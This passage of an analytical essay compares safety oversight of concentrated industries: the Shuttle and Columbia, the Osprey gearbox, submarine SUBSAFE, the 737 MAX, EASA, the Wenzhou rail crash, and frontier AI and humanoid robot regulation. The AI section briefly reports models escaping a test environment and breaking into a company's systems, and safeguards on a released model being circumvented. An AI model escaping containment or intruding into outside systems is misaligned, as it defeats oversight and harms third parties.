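The contract did include incentives for safety. United Space Alliance had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee, though it also kept 35% of any cost savings. NASA still owned the Shuttles and decided whether each mission would fly, but it gave up much of its own checking. It moved from "oversight", in which government inspectors examined the work themselves, to "insight", in which they relied more on reviews, audits and performance data. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than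 half.

Some people inside the program objected before the change. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in August 1995. He said a government team and a contractor team had always checked each other's work, and he called the plan to end this the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent committee, warned that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". But when the panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996, it found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a team set up by NASA warned that cost-cutting was weakening the program's ability to manage risk.

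On February 1, 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth and all seven astronauts died. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted photographs of the damage. Program managers did not authorize them, because they had already decided that foam strikes were a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the contract had eroded NASA's engineering ability. Experienced engineers had changed jobs, less experienced ones had moved into management, and the agency had come to rely on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to find and fix problems. The board judged that the changes of the mid-1990s made an already troubled safety system "simultaneously weaker and more complex".

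### How much of the damage came from consolidation?

The Shuttle program's budget also lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. A cut that large would have reduced staff and inspections no matter how many contractors there were.

The timing helps separate the two causes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the program's annual budget fell from $4.05 billion in fiscal year 1993 to a low of $2.91 billion in 1998. About four-fifths of that drop came by 1996, before the contract took effect, though part of it was due to canceling a new rocket motor. NASA's own Shuttle staff shrank from 3,781 in 1993 to 2,596 in 1996 and 1,718 in 2002, so more than half of those losses also came before United Space Alliance took over. The board attributes the staff losses at NASA's centers to both general job cuts and the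 contract.

The two causes were also linked, because NASA consolidated its contracts largely to save money. The new contract combined the work of several companies and also transferred safety inspections from the government to the contractor. But NASA could have combined the contracts and kept its inspectors, which would have preserved the cross-checking that Garcia wanted to protect.

There is little reason to think consolidation caused the accident itself. The External Tank never came under United Space Alliance, because Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the tank contract, resisted the transfer. Foam had also been striking Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had become used to it. NASA had made the same kind of mistake with Challenger, a decade before the contract. The agency and the rocket maker Morton Thiokol came to treat repeated problems with a seal as an acceptable risk,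 until the seal failed.

After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programs, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Safety staff at its field centers continued to get most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no independent safety group with the power to halt a mission. It proposed giving such a group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the others. When Columbia flew a few months later, managers who were also responsible for cost and schedule still made the decisions about foam.

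### The Osprey's unresolved risks

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. *V-22 Program Update* (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026), testimony to Congress by the officers in charge, calls it the world's only operational tiltrotor. Bell and Boeing build it together, and a Joint Program Office manages it for the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy. This arrangement predates the 1990s mergers, since the aircraft first flew in 1989, but it shows what can happen when the Pentagon has only one source for something it considers essential.

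Four fatal Osprey accidents have killed 20 service members since 2022, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had serious Osprey accidents at rates 36% to 88% above their averages for the previous eight years. GAO also found 28 unresolved risks of airframe or engine failure that the Pentagon rated serious or medium. Their median age was about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

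*Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, explains how the auditors counted 28 risks. The program office had assessed 79 risks since 2010 and closed 45, meaning it had taken steps against them and accepted whatever risk remained. GAO then set aside six of the other 34, such as the risk of hitting birds, because they apply to military aircraft in general. Some news reports call the remaining 28 "catastrophic", a label from the Navy's own review that describes how bad a failure could be, regardless of how likely it is.

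The three services did not routinely tell one another what they had learned. From 2020 until May 2025 they held no joint meeting to share knowledge of the aircraft and its emergency procedures. An Air Force officer told GAO that crews had to rely on friends in other units, and a Marine officer described "underground" information sharing, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Air Force officer also mentioned lawyers and delays after accidents. Having a single manufacturer did not make the services share safety information routinely, even though they belonged to the same country's armed forces, flew nearly the same aircraft and had no commercial secrets to protect from one another.

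### What the program knew about the gearbox

The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the Osprey program, released its own review on the same day as GAO. NAVAIR (2025) considers the aircraft airworthy as long as crews follow the current restrictions. The review is much more critical of how the program handled dangers it knew about, and the gearbox is the clearest example.

Each rotor has a gearbox that transmits the engine's power to it. Its gears are made of a steel alloy called X-53, which sometimes contains tiny foreign particles known as inclusions. A crack can start at an inclusion and spread until the gear breaks. A damaged gear often sheds metal chips into the oil, where a magnetic detector picks them up and warns the crew.

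Bell's engineers assessed this danger in 2014, 2020 and 2022, according to documents that the aviation publication The Air Current reviewed. Depending on their assumptions, they expected from one catastrophic failure in ten million flight hours to more than one in a million. The standard for commercial aviation is one in a billion. The estimates assumed that pilots would land promptly after a chip warning, but the flight manual did not require them to.

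An Air Force crew flying off Japan on November 29, 2023, received its first chip warning 49 minutes before the aircraft crashed. After a third warning, the manual's advice was to land as soon as practical, but the pilot could choose when and where, and at first continued toward Okinawa. A gear broke apart, the left rotor lost thrust, and all eight people on board died. Investigators considered an inclusion in the metal a possible cause of the crack, but they could not prove it because later damage had obscured the evidence.

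Pentagon guidance requires user representatives to formally agree before a program accepts a serious risk. The services therefore had a way to object to the gearbox risk or demand stricter landing rules. But NAVAIR did not share Bell's assessments widely outside the program office. Investigators asked the office's safety chief whether the Air Force had accepted the serious risks identified in 2014 and 2020, and the chief replied, "Those risks were not processed."

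NAVAIR's review found 22 cases since 2006 in which inclusions had cracked gears, three of them catastrophic failures, The Aviationist reports. The program office formally accepted the overall risk in March 2024, four months after the crash. It had been similarly slow to deal with a clutch that could slip and then re-engage violently. That problem first appeared in 2010, but the program took no effective steps against its worst consequences until 2023, according to The Air Current. The clutch problem had caused a crash in June 2022 that killed five Marines.

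### Was the government or the manufacturer to blame?

The government was responsible for most of the documented mismanagement. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* reports that parts failures played a role in seven of the 12 most serious accidents of the previous four years, and that the program office had already listed those risks. Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had led to little action because nobody had to track whether the program followed their advice. The manufacturer's engineers had described the gearbox danger in writing, but the government office that received their work did not pass it on to the crews.

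The manufacturers' share of the blame is harder to judge. The Aviationist's account of the Navy review attributes the 2023 gear failure to poor quality control at the steelmaker Universal Stainless. But The Air Current had earlier reported that inclusions had turned up in X-53 from several producers and that many were too small for existing inspection methods to detect. If so, poor quality control at one steelmaker is not the full explanation, and buying from another would not have solved the problem.

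A better manufacturing process could have reduced the risk of gear failures in the Osprey. Jet engine makers already melted some alloys three times to remove more impurities, but the Osprey's gears used steel melted twice. A program assessment in December 2024 estimated that triple-melted steel would cut failures from inclusions (impurities trapped in the metal) by 85%, according to The Air Current. Bell had also noted in 2014 that better vibration monitoring might detect a slow-growing crack, but the first monitoring kits were still being installed in December 2025. The public evidence does not show whether Bell and Boeing pressed for these improvements or whether the government declined to pay for them. Officials told GAO that funding priorities had shifted over time.

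Neither explanation covers the whole accident record. Moldafsky reports that investigators listed 242 causes for serious Osprey accidents, of which 138 were human error during operations and 73 were failures of parts and systems. An accident can have several causes, and these categories can hide connections between them. Investigators may record a pilot's decision to fly on after a chip warning as human error, even if nobody had explained what the warning could mean.

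Lawsuits have not settled the question either. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the government contractor defense protected the manufacturers from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Hawaii (Marine Corps Times, *Family of Marine killed in Hawaii Osprey crash loses lawsuit*, 2018). Under terms the Supreme Court set in 1988, the defense covers a company that followed specifications the government approved and warned the government of dangers the government did not know about. A manufacturer therefore has a legal reason to tell its customer about a defect, but much less reason to tell the people who fly the aircraft.

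Two newer cases are unresolved. *Boeing, Rolls-Royce Get Suit Over Osprey Crash Trimmed* (Curley, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a judge removed claims of misrepresentation and breach of contract from a lawsuit over the June 2022 crash but did not dismiss the whole case. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing, Bell Textron Avoid State-Law Case Over V-22 Osprey Crash* (2026) reports that another judge dismissed state-law claims over the crash off Japan but allowed the families to sue again under federal maritime law. Neither ruling decided whether the aircraft or its steel was defective.

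NAVAIR can ground the Navy and Marine Corps versions of the Osprey because it holds airworthiness authority over them, and the Air Force holds the same authority over its own version. NAVAIR grounded the fleet for three months after the crash off Japan. But it did not regularly reconsider an aircraft's airworthiness after certifying it, so risks could build up without anyone having to decide whether the aircraft should keep flying. NAVAIR also managed the Osprey program while judging its risks.

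The Pentagon had less leverage as the dominant buyer than it appeared to, because three services with different missions, budgets and tolerance for risk had to share it. Dougherty and Walsh testified in February 2026 that a new forum of senior officers was overseeing the Osprey program and that NAVAIR had closed 24 of the 32 recommendations from its review. In July, GAO still listed all five of its own recommendations as open. The program began installing gearboxes made with triple-melted steel in January 2026, and the Marine Corps plans to have improved gearboxes across its fleet by January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*.

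### Submarines: few builders and a good record

The American submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a pipe carrying seawater had probably failed. Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification program meant only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure that it can surface if water gets in. The Navy restricted the depth and maneuvers of each existing submarine until it passed an independent recertification.

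SUBSAFE depends on a technical authority, a body outside a program's management that sets its safety requirements and alone can waive them. A manager whose submarine is late and over budget cannot decide alone to accept a weaker pipe joint. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the manager needs approval from both the organization responsible for the requirement and the one that checks compliance.

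An older office called Naval Reactors applies the same principle to the nuclear power plants on submarines and other ships. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy and is responsible for each plant from design to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, long enough to live with the results of a decision. The office records the reason for every technical requirement, so later engineers know what they would give up by changing it. Contractors put their recommendations in writing after other engineers have reviewed them. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to look for its weaknesses themselves.

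By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy lost another submarine, the Scorpion, in 1968, but it had not completed SUBSAFE certification, and no certified submarine has sunk.

The Columbia board contrasted this system with NASA's, which also had clear safety requirements but waived them more easily. Shuttle managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule, while SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. The Navy also did more to learn from accidents, including NASA's. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of Challenger, whereas NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

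The board found another example in the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The rockets it checked had a failure probability of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent checking may not account for the whole gap, because military and commercial launches also differ in other ways.

The submarine system has not caught everything. In 2021 a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying about three decades of strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. The foundry was the Navy's leading supplier of such castings. No submarine sank as a result, but a technical authority can be misled for years if a supplier controls the test data and the Navy has few other suppliers to compare it with.

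### The number of companies or the technical authority?

Nuclear submarines have had a better safety record since the number of yards building them fell, which suggests that having few companies is not the main danger. Several yards built them when the Thresher sank, but since the 1970s only two have, now owned by General Dynamics and HII. Sorting the cases by both factors shows that the number of companies explains little.

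| | Many companies or yards | Few companies or yards |
|---|---|---|
| **No independent technical authority** | Shuttle in 1986: Challenger lost. Submarine hulls and piping in 1963: Thresher lost. | Shuttle in 2003: Columbia lost. |
| **Independent technical authority** | Naval reactors in the 1960s: no reactor accident. | Naval reactors and SUBSAFE since the 1970s: no reactor accident, no certified submarine lost. |

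The Thresher is an unusually close comparison because the same yard built the submarine's reactor compartment and its piping. Naval Reactors controlled the standards for the reactor compartment, while nothing as strict applied to the piping. The comparison is imperfect because the reactor shut down during the accident, leaving the submarine without the power it needed to drive itself to the surface.

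Still, these are only a few cases, and the Columbia board chose its examples because they had succeeded. It did not look for organizations that failed despite having an independent authority. The Navy programs also had stable funding, and they could test a submarine at gradually increasing depths, while every Shuttle flight involved a full launch and return. These advantages may explain some of the success credited to technical authority.

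The Osprey shows that the formal power to stop flights is not enough to ensure safety. NAVAIR had that power, but it was too close to the program and did not keep reviewing risks after certification. A technical authority seems to need independence, its own engineers and a duty to keep reviewing risks. Where these were in place, systems built by only a few companies have operated safely for decades.

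Consolidation can still make such an authority harder to maintain. NASA lost many of its engineers as it shifted work to United Space Alliance, and an agency that depends on a contractor's expertise will struggle to overrule it. Stopping is also more disruptive when there is no substitute. Only the Shuttle could launch the remaining American, European and Japanese parts of the International Space Station, so every delay to the Shuttle delayed the station. Boeing's 737 MAX raises related questions about a regulator that relies on the company it regulates.

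### Does anyone have this authority over frontier AI?

No body has comparable authority over frontier AI at the end of 2026. Developers largely decide for themselves which tests a model must pass before release, and they can revise their rules or make exceptions. Their position is much like that of the Shuttle program, where the people responsible for the schedule also judged the risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models, and outside reviewers can criticize a developer's safety claims, but neither can overrule a developer's decision to release a model.

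The European Union and China come closer. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model on the European market or withdraw it. The developer could still use the model internally or sell it elsewhere. China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch, so its regulators can block a release. But the assessment mostly covers forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

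Some of the conditions that made technical authority work for submarines are missing in AI. The Navy could impose SUBSAFE through its contracts. An AI authority would lack that buying power, so it would need legal powers. It would also need engineers who understand the technology well enough to challenge a company's claims. Governments have some, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed, but most work for the companies.

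The requirements are a harder problem. An engineer can specify the pressure a pipe joint must withstand and then test it, but nobody can yet write an equally precise requirement that a model will not deceive its users, or a test that would prove the model meets it.

SUBSAFE covers only some of the things that can go wrong on a submarine. An AI authority could still start in a similar way, with a few requirements that inspectors can check, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, keeping records of what AI agents do, and completing specified tests before release. These rules would take the power to grant exceptions away from the people trying to meet a launch date, though they would not guarantee that a model is safe.

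Consolidation could help this authority, because a small staff could get to know three developers much better than thirty, as Naval Reactors knows its few contractors. But if a government relied on a single developer, officials would face pressure to grant it a waiver. It would probably be easier to establish the authority before the government becomes that dependent. The Navy created SUBSAFE only after losing the Thresher, but its reactor safety program began with the Nautilus, its first nuclear-powered ship.

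## Do governments go easier on the safety of their national champions?

Submarine builders sell to one navy, but most national champions have to win customers abroad. This gives their governments reasons both to relax and to tighten safety rules for them.

A government has several reasons to be lenient with a national champion. The company employs many voters, brings in export income and may have no domestic substitute. If extra testing takes a few months, the company can lose orders to a foreign rival. Its engineers also know the product better than the officials who inspect it. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees, and this can happen without bribery or bad faith.

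Governments have reason to be strict with their national champions because an accident hurts the state's prestige and exports. Foreign regulators accept an aircraft partly because they trust the authority that certified it, so a crash can damage their trust in everything else that authority approves. The company's own losses can also be huge. By January 2020, two 737 MAX crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

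Which reason matters more to officials may depend on timing. A quick approval brings immediate benefits, while an accident may never happen. If officials think this way, they will be lenient before an accident and strict after one. The cases of Boeing, Airbus and China's railways provide a rough test of this prediction.

### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. In 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead, which would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

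The MAX's larger engines sat farther forward and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS read only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

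On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push a Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had left most of the work of certifying the MAX to Boeing. American law has let the FAA delegate certification tasks for more than 50 years. Under a program it created in 2005, a manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA's own engineers were supposed to review new and safety-critical features. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79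 of 91.

The arrangement put those employees in a difficult position. In an internal Boeing survey that same month, 39% of them said they had experienced undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which they raised a safety concern inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In the Osprey program, engineers' warnings about the gearbox similarly went no further than a program office.

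The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. Its draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

### Was this leniency toward a champion?

The official inquiries agree on much of what happened but disagree about how to describe it. The Democratic staff called what happened regulatory capture and said the FAA's oversight was grossly insufficient. In a statement carried by AJOT, the committee's senior Republicans replied that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind some decisions needed another look. Both can be right, since a regulator can follow a process that years of industry pressure have weakened.

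The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The panel concluded that with enough FAA involvement, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency.

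Some evidence suggests that the FAA favored Boeing. Senior FAA managers sided with the company against their own specialists over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 cases against Boeing for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if the company broke the agreement. By comparison, Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service said outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety.

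The House investigators examined only Boeing's certification unit, so there is no comparison with companies that matter less to the United States. They cite FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Boeing's share of the MAX tasks was no higher, at 87%, although the two figures may count different things. The FAA was also delegating such work from 2010 to 2018, when American airlines had an excellent safety record, with only one passenger death. There is therefore strong evidence that the FAA relied too heavily on Boeing, but weaker evidence that it did so because Boeing was a national champion.

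### Four days in March 2019

China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the Ethiopian crash. It did so within 20 hours, according to Zhou and Lu's *China’s ‘zero tolerance’ attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*. Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reports that the order covered all 96 of the aircraft that Chinese airlines were flying. That was about a quarter of the world's MAX fleet.

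The FAA told foreign regulators the same day that it had no data to justify action. On March 12 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended all MAX flights in Europe from 19:00 UTC, under an airworthiness directive and EASA's *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019). That evening the FAA's acting head said its review still provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

On the morning of March 13, Boeing called Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and showed him that the two aircraft had followed similar paths and that a part found in Ethiopia was in the position that allows MCAS to operate. Bahrami went straight to the acting administrator and recommended grounding the fleet. The FAA announced its order at 3 p.m. in Washington, 24 hours after the European suspension took effect. Boeing (2019) said that day that it still had "full confidence" in the aircraft but recommended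 suspending flights worldwide to reassure the public.

FAA engineers suggested grounding the MAX because the crashes looked alike, according to an inspector general's report described by Airlinerwatch (2023). One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's limit, but never finished it, and managers did not review it because it lacked detailed flight data. HSToday reports that the inspector general also concluded that the FAA's response to the accidents was consistent with its usual risk process. So the delay in grounding the plane may have come from a high standard of proof as much as from a wish to protect Boeing. But that standard kept a dangerous aircraft in the air until Boeing supplied the evidence against it.

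China had reasons besides safety to ground the 737 MAX first. It usually followed the FAA's lead, and breaking with it gave Beijing a possible bargaining chip in trade talks, as the Oman Observer's *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019) noted. China's state-owned aircraft maker, Comac, was also developing the C919 to compete with the 737. EASA regulates Airbus, Boeing's only large rival. Yet Singapore, Australia and Mongolia had no competing airliner to protect, and they also grounded the MAX before the United States did. A trade motive might explain why China was willing to go first, but not why so many others reached the same judgment.

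After the accidents, the FAA became much stricter. It kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and inspected each one individually. In December 2020, Congress limited what the agency could delegate. This fits the prediction that regulators are lenient before an accident and strict afterward, although an ordinary company would probably also have faced tougher treatment after 346 deaths.

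### Did the merger with McDonnell Douglas ruin Boeing's safety culture?

A popular explanation for the MAX crashes starts with the defense consolidation of the 1990s. In this account, engineers ran Boeing until it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, when managers from the smaller company took over and put profit first.

There is evidence for this view. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas before becoming Boeing's president, told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that the change in Boeing's culture was intentional, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Boeing moved its headquarters away from its Seattle engineers in 2001. Current and former employees told House investigators that cost and schedule had gradually replaced safety as the main concern. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares from 2013 to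 2019, and argued that this may have left too little for safety testing.

But the employees chose to approach the committee, and they were looking back after two crashes. Regulators approved the MAX twenty years after the merger. Jim McNerney, who was chief executive when Boeing launched the aircraft, had come from 3M and General Electric. Serious design flaws also got through before the merger. Two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994, killed 157 people, and investigators eventually concluded that the rudders had probably moved the opposite way from the pilots' commands.

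Competition from Airbus and the delegation program of 2005 could each have caused the MAX's problems without the merger, but their effects are hard to separate from the merger's. For example, battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, and safety investigators found flawed assumptions by Boeing and weak FAA oversight. Those failures may reflect a culture damaged by the merger, or they may reflect the new delegation program, under which Boeing also developed the 787.

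The merger's effect on the market is less disputed than its effect on Boeing's culture. It left Boeing as the only American maker of large airliners, so officials who wanted an American alternative to the A320neo could get one only from Boeing.

### Airbus and its multinational regulator

Airbus is a more obvious state champion than Boeing. European governments set it up and lent it money that it had to repay only if its aircraft sold, which the World Trade Organization ruled partly illegal. France, Germany and Spain still own about a quarter of its shares. But EASA, which has certified Airbus designs since 2003, answers to the European Union as a whole. Most member states have little or no stake in Airbus, and no single government can order the agency to approve an aircraft.

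EASA's record is mixed. Ice had blocked airspeed sensors on several Airbus A330s and A340s before Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people. EASA knew of such incidents but did not order airlines to replace the suspect sensors until that August. Investigators blamed the crew's response as well as the sensors, but EASA, a multinational regulator, had still waited for a fatal accident before acting on a known fault, much as the FAA did.

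A more recent case went better. In October 2025 an A320 operated by the American airline JetBlue suddenly pitched down, injuring passengers. Airbus suspected that solar radiation had corrupted data in a flight computer. On November 28 it warned airlines, and EASA issued an emergency order the same day requiring a fix before the affected aircraft could carry passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft needed the fix, more than half of the A320 fleet, on one of the busiest travel weekends of the year in the United States. EASA required it even though nobody had died. But Airbus had asked for the restriction, so the case is weak evidence of whether EASA would overrule a reluctant company. Most of the affected aircraft also needed only a quick software change, which made it easier for EASA to be strict.

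Like every major aviation regulator, EASA relies on the manufacturer's engineers. A regulator that belongs to several states may be harder for one government to pressure, but it does not necessarily know more about the aircraft.

### The Wenzhou train collision

China's Ministry of Railways had a much deeper conflict of interest than the FAA. It planned railway lines, ran the trains, approved the equipment and oversaw safety. High-speed rail was also a showpiece that China hoped to export.

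On July 23, 2011, lightning damaged signaling equipment near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The equipment then showed an occupied stretch of track as empty, and one high-speed train ran into the back of another, killing 40 people. Workers buried parts of the wreckage at the site within a day, then dug them up after a public outcry.

The State Council, China's cabinet, took railway officials off the investigation team after criticism that the ministry was investigating itself. The inquiry's report, published that December, blamed serious design flaws in signaling equipment from a state-owned company. It also found that the ministry had put the equipment into use without vetting it properly, and criticized the emergency response. The report held 54 officials responsible, including Liu Zhijun, the minister who had driven the rapid expansion. The Communist Party had removed him for corruption five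 months before the crash.

China slowed its trains, suspended approvals of new lines and ordered safety checks across the network. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry. A new state company took over the trains, and a separate National Railway Administration took over safety regulation. The separation was partial, because both still belonged to the state and the company inherited nearly all of the ministry's staff. The crash was only one reason for breaking up the ministry, along with corruption and heavy debt.

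China has since built the world's largest high-speed network, and no accident on it has come close to Wenzhou's death toll. A one-party state disciplined its national champion, at least after a disaster the public could see. Better equipment and experience may have contributed as much to the safety record as the new regulator did.

### What governments are doing for AI companies, and to the rules

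All three of the largest AI markets support companies of their own, and all three have changed their safety rules at the same time.

The United States has eased permits for data centers and backed Stargate, a plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in computing, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order setting federal policy on safe AI and replaced it with one on maintaining American dominance. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal law applied specifically to language models. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The link between championing the industry and loosening its rules is explicit, because the administration presents regulation as a threat to American leadership.

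State governments have been stricter. In September 2025, California, where the leading developers are based, required them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. If governments simply went easier on their champions, we would not expect this from the one with the most local jobs and tax income at stake.

Washington's position shifted in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on a large scale, and OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how these events led a reluctant White House to set terms for who may use the most powerful models. Anthropic also had to shut off Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, for every user within days of its launch, after someone found a way around its safeguards and export controls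 became a factor. This resembles the strictness that followed the MAX and Wenzhou accidents, but it came before any mass-casualty accident. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government, though, so its treatment is a poor guide to how officials would treat a company they liked.

The Chinese government supports AI adoption across the economy more than it supports any single developer. Its "AI+" plan calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although Rhodium Group points out that these targets are vague. In March 2025 the government also announced a state-backed fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan for fields including AI and robotics.

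China has added rules while doing this. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, and a revised cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks. But the government left a comprehensive AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan. JPMorganChase considers the American environment more favorable to innovation because China supervises algorithms, content and data flows, but it thinks the gap is narrower than people often claim. Much of that supervision protects the party's control of information, so it shows that Beijing is willing to burden its companies for political reasons, but not that it would do so to prevent accidents.

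The European Union has the strictest AI law and the clearest example of a champion shaping it. During negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had the developer Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The other governments and the European Parliament rejected this, and the final law kept binding rules, with lighter duties for many open models. This is some evidence that a national champion has less influence over rules made by several governments than over rules made by one.

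Resistance has since weakened. The AI Act requires documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, while promoting investment in European AI, the European Commission proposed delaying some of these requirements by up to 16 months. It correctly said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but it also presented the delay as help for European competitiveness.

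The timing alone does not prove that support for champions caused any of this loosening. American officials who dislike regulation might have cut the rules even without a rivalry to cite. Europe may also have been strict partly because it has mainly been regulating other countries' champions, since most of the leading models sold there are American or Chinese.

### Humanoid robots and the standards they lack

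The likely champions in humanoid robots are Chinese. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. AgiBot of Shanghai shipped more than 5,000 and Unitree of Hangzhou more than 4,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure shipped about 150 each. Many buyers were laboratories, schools and showrooms, so the numbers measure manufacturing more than useful work. Rhodium Group attributes China's lead to its electronics factories, which can redesign a product and increase production quickly, and to its control of magnets and batteries that foreign robot makers need.

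Safety standards have not caught up with these machines. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, relies on cutting a robot's power to make it safe. But a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that assist people, but it was not written with walking humanoids in mind. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

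National delegations vote on ISO standards, but engineers from manufacturers and testing companies do much of the drafting. American robot makers such as Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics have taken part in the work on balancing robots. This resembles Boeing's role in certifying the MAX, since in both cases the people who know the most also have a product to sell. The ISO process is less dangerous in one respect, because competitors from several countries have to agree on the text.

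China has also set up its own committee for humanoid robot standards, under its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The founders of Unitree and AgiBot are among the committee's vice-chairs, and the ministry's main job is to help the industry grow. This resembles the old railway ministry, though a standards committee has much less power. Rhodium Group expects China to develop technology at home, prove it works and then promote global standards that suit Chinese companies.

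Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU comes closest to binding rules. From January 2027, its new Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning. American workplace regulators have no standard specifically for robots. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance. No court had examined either account at the time, and no regulator had been able to check the robots before the dispute.

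The United States is adding restrictions on Chinese robots faster than it is adding safety rules for robots. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported robots threaten national security. In December the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, and members of Congress have proposed barring federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids. These measures deal with spying, sabotage and dependence on China, and none of them would restrict an American humanoid, even one that had fallen on a worker.

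### Can a rival's regulator keep a champion safe?

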